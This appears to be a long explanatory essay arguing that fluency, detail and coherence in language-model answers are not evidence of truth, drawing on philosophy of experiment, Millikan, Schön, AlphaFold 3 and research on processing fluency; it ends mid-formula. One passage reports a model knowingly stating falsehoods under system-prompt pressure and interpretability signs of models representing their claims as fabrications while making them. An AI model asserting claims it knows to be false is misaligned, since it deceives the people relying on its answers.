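# Why fluent, detailed and coherent output is no evidence that a language model's claim is true

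## Artifacts, confabulation and what counts as evidence

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write much that is true, but their false claims tend to come in the same fluent prose, with the same sort of names, dates and figures. A detailed, coherent answer is therefore no evidence that the model drew on fact, even though a reader who cannot look the matter up has only the answer to go on.

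Long before language models existed, experimenters faced a similar temptation to trust results that might be artifacts. An artifact is a feature of a result that comes from the instrument or the procedure rather than from the thing under study. Suppose an observer points an early telescope at Jupiter and sees a bright dot beside the planet. The dot may be a moon, or it may be a stray reflection between the lenses, and looking at it longer won't settle which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), one might well believe that Galileo's primitive telescope produced spurious spots of light, and anyone who works with complex apparatus faces the same problem of telling valid results from artifacts. The physicist Allan Franklin lists several strategies for solving it. One is to argue from the results themselves, on the ground that no plausible malfunction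 would produce that pattern. We can call this a self-vouching argument. Whether it carries over to a language model depends on what sort of instrument a language model is.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, a loop that Rathkopf (2026) describes in *From Hallucination to Reliability*. The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers until the tokens that actually come next receive high probabilities. In preference training, which follows, human or automated raters compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to make the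 preferred kind of answer more probable. (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection".) The loop does not include looking up claims unless developers attach a search tool. The same steps that put "Paris" after "The capital of France is" can put a date of birth after the name of a man who never lived. Both stages of training favour wording that looks right, which largely explains why the false date appears in a well-written sentence.

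### Confabulation, and what it is not

A confabulation is a false claim that a language model makes up, without intent to deceive, and presents in the same way as its true claims. Like the spurious spot, it comes from the instrument, in this case the model, and not from the subject of the claim.

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, cite a clinical definition of it as a disorder in which a patient generates a false memory without intending to deceive. They give several reasons why people increasingly prefer the word to "hallucination", mainly that it does not suggest a program has sense experiences. They also grant that both words are analogies with human psychiatry, so readers should not infer much from either.

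Telling a confabulation from a lie is harder than the definition suggests. A liar asserts a claim while believing it to be false, and language models do something similar. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Steered by a system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives the model before any user arrives), the model sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false and the request as low in harm, so these falsehoods were not confabulations.

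Some cases are near the border between confabulation and lying. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. One recurring theme was "fabrication awareness", in which the descriptions showed the model representing facts as fabrications while it was inventing them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers ran the tool on transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, and the tool's descriptions can be wrong. It gives some reason to think that part of what passes for confabulation is closer to lying than the word implies, but it doesn't show how much. A reader who has only the answer sees the same kind of prose in either case.

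Errors copied from the training data belong in a separate category. Suppose a county history misprints the year a bridge opened as 1887, and a model trained on that book repeats the date. The model has reproduced its source faithfully, and the error is the printer's. Rathkopf's analysis excludes such cases. It covers outputs that misrepresent their target (on the usual reading of outputs of that kind), do so non-strategically, and do so because of the model's generative activity rather than the training data or the input. An outsider can seldom apply the last condition to a particular sentence, because outsiders can seldom search the training data.

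Rathkopf calls such outputs "hallucinations". He thinks the word invites a misleading comparison with human perception but suspects it is too late to replace it. Most people use it much more loosely than he does. Anthropic's audits include "input hallucination", where a model misreports the contents of a file it has been given. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, whatever the source of the error. Published hallucination rates therefore mix confabulations with copied errors, and are better read as rates of false answers.

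### Four features of an invented biography

Someone might ask a language model about the life of a little-known engineer and get the four sentences below. The man, the reservoir and the gate are made up for illustration.

> Hugh Pellering (1871–1938) was a Scottish hydraulic engineer who learned his trade in a Dundee shipyard. In 1904 he designed a self-opening flood gate for the Tarrow reservoir, whose dam had burst two winters earlier and drowned eleven people. The gate opened without an operator once the water stood 40 centimetres above its normal level, and by 1912 nine other Scottish reservoirs had installed it. Pellering retired in 1931 with failing eyesight and died in Perth seven years later.

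The passage reads well for several reasons, and the easiest way to pull them apart is to spoil them one at a time.

Scrambling the grammar, so that the second sentence becomes "Pellering gate self-open design, Tarrow 1904, dam burst before", removes the fluency but keeps most of the information. Fluent wording is grammatical, well organised, easy to read and in the right register.

If we restore the grammar but write only that Pellering "was an engineer who made reservoirs safer and retired late in life", the text is as fluent as the original but loses its detail, meaning specific content such as names, dates, figures and circumstances. The original has a good deal of detail, including some that nobody would have missed if it were left out, such as the 40 centimetres and the failing eyesight.

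If we put the detail back but have him die in Perth in 1929, the sentence is still smooth and specific, but he now retires two years after his death. This breaks consistency, which is the absence of contradiction among the statements. In the original, the dates agree, since seven years after his retirement in 1931 is 1938, which matches the first line.

Last, suppose we replace the dam and the gate with statements that in 1904 he visited Lisbon, that he owned a share in a bakery and that his sister married a dentist. These statements are consistent, but learning that one is true would give no reason to believe the next. The original statements support each other, because a burst dam gives the reservoir's owners a reason to want a flood gate, and a gate that works gives other owners a reason to buy one. Coherence is this mutual support, where each statement is more probable given the others,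 and it is a stronger property than consistency.

The account of Hugh Pellering's life is fluent, detailed, consistent and coherent, but he did not exist. This example shows only that a false account can have all four features. They are evidence of truth only if true claims have them more often than false claims do.

### The likelihood ratio

The standard way to express that comparison is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a feature if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

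LR = P(feature | true) / P(feature | false)

A reader can apply the ratio by converting their prior confidence into odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back into a probability. A ratio of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

The figures in this example are made up but plausible. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true and 200 false, and that 99% of the true answers and 98% of the false ones are fluent. Then 792 true answers and 196 false ones are fluent, so 80.2% of the 988 fluent answers are true. Noticing that an answer is fluent should therefore raise a reader's confidence in it only from 80% to 80.2%.

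Of the twelve discarded answers, eight are true and four are false, so an answer that is not fluent deserves only 67% confidence. Bad grammar would be a real warning sign in this example, but it is so rare that its absence is almost no evidence that an answer is true.

A feature found in 90% of true answers but only 30% of false ones has a ratio of 3, and would move the same reader from 80% confidence to about 92%. Such a feature is diagnostic, meaning that its ratio differs enough from 1 to change a reasonable reader's confidence. Four features with ratios of 1.01, even if each added something the others did not, would bring the reader only to 80.6%.

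In these terms, the claim that fluent, detailed and coherent output is no evidence of truth means that, among one language model's answers to one kind of question, fluency, detail and coherence are about as common in the false answers as in the true ones. Their likelihood ratios are therefore too close to 1 to matter, though they need not be exactly 1, which would be a strange coincidence.

Both restrictions matter. Without "one language model", fluency could easily be evidence of truth, because a modern model writes better and is more accurate than one from 2019, so a clumsy paragraph might be a sign that an old or weak model wrote it. Without "one kind of question", the amount of detail could simply reflect the topic. A model may give long, accurate answers about the Eiffel Tower and short, inaccurate ones about a culvert in Fife. Length would then predict truth across all the answers together,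 but not among the answers about culverts.

Some measurements look relevant but don't compare one model's false answers with its own true ones. Sui and colleagues scored dialogue responses for narrativity, meaning how strongly a trained classifier rated a text as a story, and found that hallucinated responses scored higher on average in all three datasets they examined. In FaithDial, the averages were 0.62 for hallucinated responses and 0.52 for truthful ones. In HaluEval, they were 0.655 and 0.638, a small gap compared with the spread within each group. These two results don't show that a model's claim is less likely to be true when it reads like a story, because people wrote the original responses in FaithDial, and HaluEval compares false answers generated with ChatGPT to the dataset's reference answers.

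### How often current models answer falsely

The 80% in the example was arbitrary. To choose a better starting figure, a reader needs to know how often a model's answers are false.

AA-Omniscience tests this with questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The test is closed-book, meaning that the model has no search tool and must answer from what it learned in training. It may also decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. On the version that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% correct and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11%.

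That last figure is the share of false answers among the responses that were not correct, so it leaves out everything the model got right. The net score implies that Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 5% of all the questions falsely. A model can also get a very low rate by rarely answering. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, more likely because it rarely answered than because it knew a lot.

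The table gives the same sums for three models, with rounded figures. The GPT-5.5 results come from Artificial Analysis's April 2026 ranking, which used an earlier set of questions.

| Model | Correct | False | Partial or no answer | False, as a share of correct and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
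| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |

These questions are hard. For the October version, the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones, which lowered most models' scores. The same models probably do much better on everyday questions or with a search tool.

A model that answers more questions correctly does not always make fewer false claims. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate on the public part of this benchmark than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but had a 6% higher hallucination rate. The company was surprised by how often Opus 5 answered confidently despite being uncertain. It saw a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1, which declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

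The last column of the table matters most to a reader. A reader who gets a definite answer to a question this hard should start out about 93% confident that it is correct if Gemini 4 Carbon wrote it, and about 76% confident if Claude Fable 5.1 did. At the illustrative ratio of 1.01, the answer's fluency would add less than a quarter of a percentage point to either figure.

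## When a pattern in the data can vouch for itself

Physicists sometimes believe a measurement mainly because of the pattern in it. In some cases they are right to, because of what they know about their instruments.

### Franklin's strategies

Franklin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven strategies, including the self-vouching argument, and adds two from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021) gives a later version of the list with ten strategies.

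Most of the strategies check a result against something outside it. An experimenter can calibrate a new spectrometer by pointing it at hydrogen and checking that the well-known lines of the Balmer series appear. If the sample sits in an oil paste, the experimenter can check that the oil's spectrum, an expected artifact, appears along with the sample's own. Agreement with theory can also support a result. When two experiments found candidates for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, they measured masses of about 81 and 80 GeV/c². Theory had predicted 82, and a background effect was unlikely to come that close by chance.

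Hacking adds two checks, which are to interfere with the object and see whether the image changes as expected, and to look at it with a different kind of instrument. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, and fluorescence microscopes, which work by different physics, show the same dots in the same places. It would take an absurd coincidence for both to produce the same false dots.

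The self-vouching argument differs from the others on the list because the experimenter points only to the result. The most similar strategy is elimination, which Franklin calls the Sherlock Holmes strategy. Scientists who claimed to have detected electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that the signals must have come from the rings because faults in the telemetry, the environment around Saturn, lightning and dust could not account for them. Boyd thinks elimination and self-vouching are redundant and that Franklin might merge them. They do rest on the same kind of knowledge, but someone using elimination rules out the possible faults one at a time, whereas someone arguing from the pattern tries to dismiss them all at once. Self-vouching is therefore much less work, but also easier to misuse.

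Written out, the argument is short:

1. The data show pattern P.
2. No plausible malfunction of the apparatus, and no plausible background effect, would produce P.
3. So the data are probably real.

Anyone can check the first premise by looking at the data. The premise about malfunctions concerns the instrument, so the data alone cannot establish it. Even when both premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. Franklin warns that none of his strategies, alone or combined, guarantees a correct result.

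### Four dots beside Jupiter

Franklin's main example is Galileo's discovery of the moons of Jupiter in 1610, which is also where this subject began. *What Does Galileo's Discovery of Jupiter's Moons Tell Us About the Process of Scientific Discovery?* (Lawson, 2002) reconstructs the reasoning from Galileo's own report. Galileo first took the dots he saw for fixed stars, then considered whether the astronomers had made a mistake. He rejected both explanations and settled on moons. On this account, he was mostly choosing between explanations of lights that he already took to be in the sky. The self-vouching argument answers a separate doubt, which is whether the lights were in the sky at all or only in the telescope.

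A stray reflection in the telescope might stay fixed in the field of view, or move when the observer tilts the tube. But lenses would not make four spots stay near one planet, swing from side to side at four different steady rates, and go into eclipse when moons on those orbits should.

Kepler's third law makes the pattern much more exact. It says that R³/T² is the same for all bodies circling the same centre, where R is the orbit's average radius and T is the time one circuit takes. For Jupiter's four large moons, modern values give a ratio of about 0.0240, with R in millions of kilometres and T in days.

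| Moon | R (million km) | T (days) | R³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Io | 0.4218 | 1.769 | 0.0240 |
| Europa | 0.6711 | 3.551 | 0.0240 |
| Ganymede | 1.0704 | 7.155 | 0.0240 |
| Callisto | 1.8827 | 16.689 | 0.0240 |

Callisto takes more than nine times as long as Io to complete an orbit, at four and a half times the distance, and the ratio still holds. This would be very unlikely to happen by accident. If a fault gave each spot a random period between 1 and 20 days, Io's period would fix the constant, and the other three would each have to fall within, say, 1% of the period that the law requires. The chance that all three would do so is about one in two million. Real optical faults don't assign periods at random, so the figure only illustrates how narrow a range of periods the law allows.

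Galileo could not have argued like this in 1610, because Kepler did not publish the law until 1619. The delay helps the argument, because nobody in 1610 could have picked observations to suit a law that had not been published. But the figures in the table come from modern instruments, so they show only that the moons obey the law. Using the law to defend Galileo's telescope would require distances and periods measured with that telescope, which would be rougher.

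Suppose someone sees the same four dots on the ceiling of a planetarium. They too go round at the right speeds, and R³/T² comes out at 0.0240 for every one, probably with less scatter than Galileo could have managed. But none of them is a moon, because engineers programmed the projector with the orbits of Jupiter's moons. The pattern could show that a telescope wasn't creating the dots, but here it is no evidence that the dots are moons. The dots may look identical in the two cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to know how the instrument produces them.

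### Millikan's drops

Robert Millikan, an American physicist, set out to show that electric charge always comes in whole multiples of one smallest unit, e, and to measure that unit. Some physicists still thought that fractions of it might exist. His method was to watch a single charged drop of oil between two metal plates. He timed its fall under gravity, switched on an electric field that pulled it up again, and timed its rise over the same distance. From the two speeds he could calculate the total charge q on the drop:

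q = (4π/3) · (9μ/2)^(3/2) · √( v₁ / (g(σ − ρ)) ) · (v₁ + v₂) / F

Here v₁ is the speed of fall, v₂ the speed of rise, μ the viscosity of air, g the acceleration due to gravity, σ and ρ the densities of oil and air, and F the strength of the field. Of these quantities, only v₂ changes when a given drop in a given field picks up an ion (a charged atom or molecule) from the air. So if charge comes in units, every change in the speed of rise must be a whole multiple of the smallest change. An experimenter could see this pattern without knowing the viscosity of air.

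In 1911 Millikan wrote that he had observed between one and two thousand changes of charge, and that every one was "one definite invariable quantity of electricity or a very small multiple". Franklin treats this as the same kind of argument as Galileo's about Jupiter's moons. A draught or a drifting voltage would change the drops' speeds by irregular amounts, and would be unlikely to change them in equal steps more than a thousand times in a row.

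In a later paper, published in 1913, Millikan gave a more precise value of e from 58 drops and stated that these were all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. His notebooks show otherwise. The historian Gerald Holton drew attention to them in the 1970s, and Franklin later studied them in detail. According to Boyd's account of Franklin's findings, Millikan recorded 175 drops between October 1911 and April 1912. Even if we count only from the first drop he published, he left out 49.

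He never worked out a value of e for 22 of the 49. Franklin supposes that he had enough data, though Boyd finds it odd that anyone would spend hours at an eyepiece and then not use the readings. He did calculate e for the other 27. Of these, twelve needed a further correction to Stokes's law (the formula for the drag on a small sphere), five had too few reliable readings, two were affected by malfunctions in the apparatus, and two more he dropped for no apparent reason.

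Of the remaining six, Millikan seems to have rejected five only because their values did not agree with what he expected. Leaving them out reduced the largest departure from the mean from 2% to 0.5%. Franklin calls this trimming, which means cutting off outlying values so that a measurement looks more precise than it was. The sixth drop, from 16 April 1912, had many readings, Millikan's two ways of calculating e from it agreed, and he had marked it for publication. But its value of e was about 40% lower than the others. He wrote "Won't work" beside it and left it out, possibly so that Felix Ehrenhaft, his opponent in the dispute over fractional charges, could not use it against him. Franklin thinks this looks like cooking, which means choosing data because they agree with a theory.

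Millikan's omissions hardly affected the value of e. When Franklin recalculated it with 25 of the missing drops included, he got 4.780 ± 0.003 (in units of 10⁻¹⁰ esu, an older unit of charge) instead of 4.778 ± 0.002. Franklin is inclined to forgive Millikan. Boyd is not, arguing that Millikan had no way of knowing the omissions would turn out to be harmless, and that the same excuse would cover anyone who does this today.

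Boyd's position is the stronger one for the self-vouching argument. Readers of the 1913 paper saw 58 drops in good agreement, and Millikan assured them that there were no others. Part of that agreement came from Millikan's choices rather than from the drops, and readers could not tell how much.

Selecting data can create a pattern that isn't there. Suppose charge could take any value, and an experimenter kept only the drops whose charge was within 0.02 of a whole number of units. Since 4% of drops would pass, after about 1,450 drops the experimenter would have 58 that all appeared to show that charge comes in units. Millikan recorded only 175 drops, so he can't have manufactured his result this way, at least from drops that carried a few units each. (The test is weak for a drop with 30 units, because even a miss of half a unit changes the calculated e by less than 2%.) The dispute over the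 1912 drops also doesn't affect the 1911 remark about changes of charge. But ruling out this kind of selection requires Millikan's notebooks, because the 58 published values alone don't show how many drops he recorded.

Leaving data out is not wrong in itself. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to measure how far the Sun's gravity bends their light. Einstein's theory predicted 1.74 seconds of arc, and the Newtonian figure was 0.87. One of the telescopes at Sobral in Brazil gave 0.86, and the astronomers left its plates out of the final result. Boyd, following the historian Daniel Kennefick, defends the omission. The team had noticed that this telescope lost focus during the eclipse, and doubted the plates before anyone had calculated a deflection from them, so their reason for rejecting the data did not depend on the answer. Blind analysis, the newest item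 on Franklin's list, requires experimenters to decide what counts as good data independently of the final result.

### What the argument needs

Franklin gives his strategies a Bayesian reading, which treats belief as a matter of degree and applies the rules of probability to it. Franklin and Howson used this approach in *It Probably Is a Valid Experimental Result* (1988) to address when to believe an experiment. Franklin used it again in *Experimental results* (1990), where he describes the probabilities as subjective and reflecting scientists' judgments.

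On this reading, the self-vouching argument is a claim that the likelihood ratio is large, because the pattern is common in real data and rare in artifacts. How rare it is in artifacts depends on all the ways in which the instrument might go wrong:

P(pattern | artifact) = w₁ · P(pattern | fault 1) + w₂ · P(pattern | fault 2) + … + u · P(pattern | unknown fault)

Each w is the share of artifacts that comes from one known fault, and u is the share that comes from faults nobody has thought of. The shares add up to 1.

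Some made-up numbers show which terms matter. Suppose real data would show the pattern 90% of the time, and the known faults, which make up 95% of artifacts, would produce it 0.1% of the time. We know nothing about the unknown faults, so we'll assume they would produce it half the time. Then P(pattern | artifact) is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.026, and the likelihood ratio is about 35. Someone who was 50% confident that the data are real would now be about 97% confident.

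If there were no unknown faults, the ratio would be 900, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the 5% assigned to faults nobody has thought of. If the known faults were ten times less likely to produce the pattern than we supposed, the ratio would rise only from 35 to 36.

In 1610 hardly anyone knew how telescopes go wrong, so a doubter could fairly have made u large. Galileo's argument still holds because the pattern is so specific. Even a fault that nobody has imagined would have to produce four sets of regular orbits around the right planet, and it would be silly to give it a 50% chance of doing that. With a vaguer pattern, such as "the spots are sharp and bright", a large u would undermine the argument.

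The formula doesn't show the effect of selection. A reader of a published result learns only that the data that reached print show the pattern. If the experimenter would have thrown away any data that didn't show it, the published data were bound to show it whether they were real or not. Both probabilities are then 1, and so is the likelihood ratio. The ratio is also 1 for the planetarium, although nobody there discarded anything, because the engineers adjusted the projector until the dots moved correctly.

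Selection can happen without bad faith. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles by plotting events against mass and searching for bumps. They usually took a bump seriously if it stood three standard deviations above the background, which happens by chance in 0.27% of the bins on a graph. Someone then pointed out how many graphs physicists were plotting every year. A thousand bins would produce two or three such bumps on average by chance, and people would notice those bumps. The physicists raised the threshold to four standard deviations, where the chance is 0.0064% and a thousand bins would produce a false bump about one time in sixteen.

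So the argument works when experimenters know how their instrument goes wrong, those faults rarely produce the pattern, and nobody has selected the data or tuned the instrument to show it.

We can reach much the same conclusion without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Mayo (1996), in *The New Experimentalism and the Bayesian Way*, criticises Franklin for his Bayesian approach. She argues that such accounts start only once the data and hypotheses are available, and that they reconstruct a scientist's reasoning afterwards without supplying the tools for getting good data. Under her own rule, we learn that an error is absent only to the extent that we used a procedure that would very probably have detected the error if it had been there, and the procedure did not detect it.

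Mayo finds this reasoning in a remark by the historian Peter Galison that if experimenters vary the conditions enough, any artifact should make the different versions of the experiment disagree. The same reasoning rules out cooking the data. An experimenter who discards every misfit has a procedure that cannot detect an error, so the absence of misfits is no evidence against one, however many good fits there are. A Bayesian and a follower of Mayo would explain the case for Galileo's moons differently, but neither would accept the dots in the planetarium as evidence.

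### Schön's curves

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, published spectacular results on transistors made from organic crystals and single molecules. His data curves were clean and matched theoretical predictions. A defender could have sincerely and correctly argued that no loose wire or contaminated sample would produce such curves, but that argument would not have ruled out fabrication.

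In 2002 an investigating committee concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. He had passed off data from one experiment as data from another and calculated some curves from equations. The agreement between those curves and theory was no evidence for his results, because he had used the theory to draw them. The defender's list of possible faults included problems with the apparatus but not misconduct by the experimenter.

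The noise in his graphs helped to give him away. Every real measurement has small random wobbles on top of the signal, and these differ from one measurement to the next. Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical wobbles. If the noise at each of 50 points could take any of ten distinguishable levels, two genuine recordings would match at every point once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, while a copy would match every time.

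Like Galileo's argument, this one relies on a pattern in the data, but here the pattern is evidence against the data. The argument worked because Schön had paid attention to the part of the curve that readers look at and not to the noise. If he had generated fresh random noise for each graph, which is easy, this particular clue would not have existed.

### AlphaFold 3 and the confidence score

Schön wanted his data to look right, but a generative model can create the same problem without anyone intending to mislead. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and most stretches of most chains fold into a definite shape. AlphaFold, a series of models from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3 generates its structures by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a structure is left.

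Some stretches of protein, which biologists call intrinsically disordered, have no fixed shape. They stay loose and extended, and change shape with their surroundings. A correct prediction would show them as loose and extended, but AlphaFold 3 sometimes generates a compact fold instead. In a passage that Rathkopf quotes, AlphaFold 3's developers acknowledged that the model "may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions".

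Training adjusted the model that produced these folds so that its output would resemble real protein structures. We should therefore expect compact, well-packed folds when the model is right, and quite often when it is wrong. A malfunction would not necessarily produce a tangle, so a fold's resemblance to thousands of real proteins doesn't show that it is correct. As with the planetarium, the user has to look for evidence elsewhere.

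Rathkopf traces that evidence to the developers' work on invented folds. They first tried to prevent these by adding structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. The older model draws disordered regions as long open loops. They report that this greatly reduced the invented folds but did not eliminate them. The rest of the work goes into catching those that remain.

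AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures for the same molecule, then ranks them to choose among them. The ranking depends partly on the confidence head, a part of the same neural network that estimates how far a generated structure departs from the one an experiment would find. The developers trained it on cases where experimental structures were available for comparison. Because this training rewarded accurate estimates of error, its estimates can reflect mistakes that the generating part of the network still makes.

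The developers also built some chemistry into the ranking. A candidate scores lower if atoms from different chains overlap heavily, since two atoms cannot occupy the same space. It scores higher if more of the protein is exposed to the surrounding liquid, as disordered regions usually are, which works against the model's tendency to fold those regions up.

The user receives the selected structure with a score for each part, called the predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT). The confidence head produces this score by estimating how accurate the structure is around each atom. Even when a fold looks convincing, a low pLDDT is a reason to suspect that the region is disordered and that the model made up the fold.

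The score is also the output of a neural network, so it could also be wrong. Rathkopf argues that we have reason to believe it because the developers tested it. They found that low scores picked out the disordered regions in proteins that were not in the data used to train the generating part. They also tested the ranking and found that it chose more accurate candidates when they generated more of them.

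In Franklin's terms this is calibration, like checking a spectrometer against the known spectrum of hydrogen. The score is credible because people compared it with known cases. Without that comparison, it would be just another plausible-looking output. The developers ran the tests themselves, and the results support the score best for proteins similar to those tested. Rathkopf likewise argues that, in general, past success is a reason to expect future success only if we know which conditions affect performance and have reason to think they haven't changed.

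He argues more broadly that we should judge the reliability of the whole workflow, which includes the model, the filters, the scores and the people who know how to read them. The generating part of AlphaFold 3 still invents structure, and nobody can trace a particular invention to a particular faulty number inside the network. But scientists can draw sound conclusions from the workflow because it removes many of the inventions and marks others as doubtful.

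Rathkopf argues that suggesting hypotheses and justifying them are not so separate in practice, because scientists have to judge which of a generative model's outputs are reliable enough to build on before the experiments are in. Rathkopf is responding to the view, which he associates with the philosopher Eamon Duede, that the model suggests hypotheses and experiment does all the justifying. On that view, the model's reliability doesn't matter much, since biologists can test any prediction in the laboratory. Rathkopf's argument seems right, because a laboratory that tested every predicted structure would have little use for the predictions.

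Rathkopf himself raises a more serious limit. The developers could build their filters because biologists already knew a good deal about disordered regions and there were experimental structures to train and test the score against. He thinks it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a generative model where nobody has comparable knowledge of the subject.

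## Why fluency does not separate true answers from false ones

AlphaFold 3 gives its users a tested confidence score. An ordinary answer from a language model usually comes without one, and readers who lack such a score tend to judge an answer partly by how easily it reads.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

In 1977 psychologists had volunteers listen to forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, and rate how likely each was to be true. In a later session they mixed twenty of these with twenty new ones, and the volunteers gave the repeated statements higher ratings. Researchers have replicated this finding, called the truth effect, more than 50 times, according to *Is it all about the feeling?*.

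Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, attribute much of the effect to processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. Repetition is only one way to make a statement easier to take in. In 1999 Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out strongly or weakly from the background. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that people judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy-to-read ones true more often, whether or not the statements were true. People are also more likely to judge a statement true if it rhymes.

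Fluency here means smooth, grammatical wording in the text. Such wording is one cause of processing fluency, which is the reader's feeling that something is easy to take in. Other causes include black ink and having heard the claim before.

People seem to learn from experience to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, presumably because the two have mostly gone together in their lives. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach trained volunteers on statements whose print colour made some easier to read than others, and every easy one was false. The volunteers then took ease as a sign of falsehood, even when it came from repetition instead of print colour.

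### What the cue needs in order to work

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described this sort of judgement in terms of cues. We can't perceive how many people die of stomach cancer, so we rely on a cue we can perceive, such as how often we hear of it. Cue validity is how well the cue predicts what we want to know. Reber and Unkelbach cite figures from 1978, when stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide but the news covered homicide far more, so news coverage was a poor cue to the number of deaths. The familiarity of a foreign city's name is a better cue to its size, because newspapers write more about big cities. It still fails for Chernobyl, which is famous because of its nuclear disaster.

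For fluency and truth, Reber and Unkelbach start from Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) · P(true) / [P(fluent | true) · P(true) + P(fluent | false) · P(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that this exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, so the probability that a fluent statement is true is just P(true), the share of true statements among those the person encounters. They conclude that fluency is a reliable guide to truth as long as this share is above one half.

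Under that assumption, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, meaning that true and false statements are equally likely to be fluent. If 90% of the statements someone meets are true, then 90% of the fluent ones are true, so a person who believed only fluent statements would be right no more often than one who believed everything.

One of the article's reviewers suggested a calculation in which fluency is stronger evidence of truth. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that repetition has made a third of the true statements fluent, but only one in 1,000 of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 333, and noticing that a statement is fluent raises the probability that it is true from 0.1% to about 25%. These numbers are arbitrary, but there is a reason to expect something like them. Only one figure for the height of the Great Pyramid is right and countless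 others are wrong, so people should mention the right figure more often than any particular wrong one.

So ease of reading is a useful cue to truth when people mostly repeat what they have some reason to believe, and when a statement reads easily because they have repeated it. High-contrast ink can fool people because it makes a statement easier to read whether or not anyone has repeated it. Reber and Unkelbach point out that a statement may also read easily because it has the same structure as statements the reader has met before, and that it could well be false even if all the earlier ones were true. In 2010 they had no experiments on this and left the question open. Language models now produce statements of this kind in enormous numbers.

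### Form is in every text, and a fact may be in none

A person used to need experience with flood gates, or at least with engineers, to write a smooth paragraph about flood gates in an engineer's style. The wording was therefore some evidence of what the author knew. A good bluffer could write such a paragraph without that knowledge, but doing it well took effort.

Next-token training routinely teaches a language model how to write a kind of text without teaching it the particular facts that the text needs. Every biography in the training data gives the model practice in conventions such as putting dates in brackets after a name, or describing an engineer's designs before his retirement and death. A million biographies provide a million examples of such conventions, but the year in which one obscure engineer was born may appear in only one text or in none.

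*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments that show how well language models have learned grammar. One test uses sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" has to agree with "man" despite the phrase between them. In 2022, versions of the early model GPT-2 did worse than chance on such sentences. Two years later, a researcher first gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla a couple of example sentences, much as one would give a person instructions, and it did better than human subjects on almost all of the nested constructions he tried.

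Models' prose is also more predictable than people's. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower figures mean more predictable text. In another experiment that Lappin describes, people and models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. Measured with the model Qwen3-VL, the people's stories had perplexities of about 12 to 14, and the models' stories about 3 to 4. On these figures, someone who took smoothness as a sign of knowledge would tend to trust the models over the people, although a language model may well find other models' prose easier to predict, and predictable prose is not quite the same as readable prose.

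### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain mathematically why language models make factual errors in well-formed answers. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers follow the requested day-month format, but they are wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

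The argument concerns base models, which have been through the first stage of training but not preference training. It compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether they are valid, called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid and appear in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can be used to do this task because it gives every statement a probability. The model counts as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors.

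The model's error rate when it writes then has a floor:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

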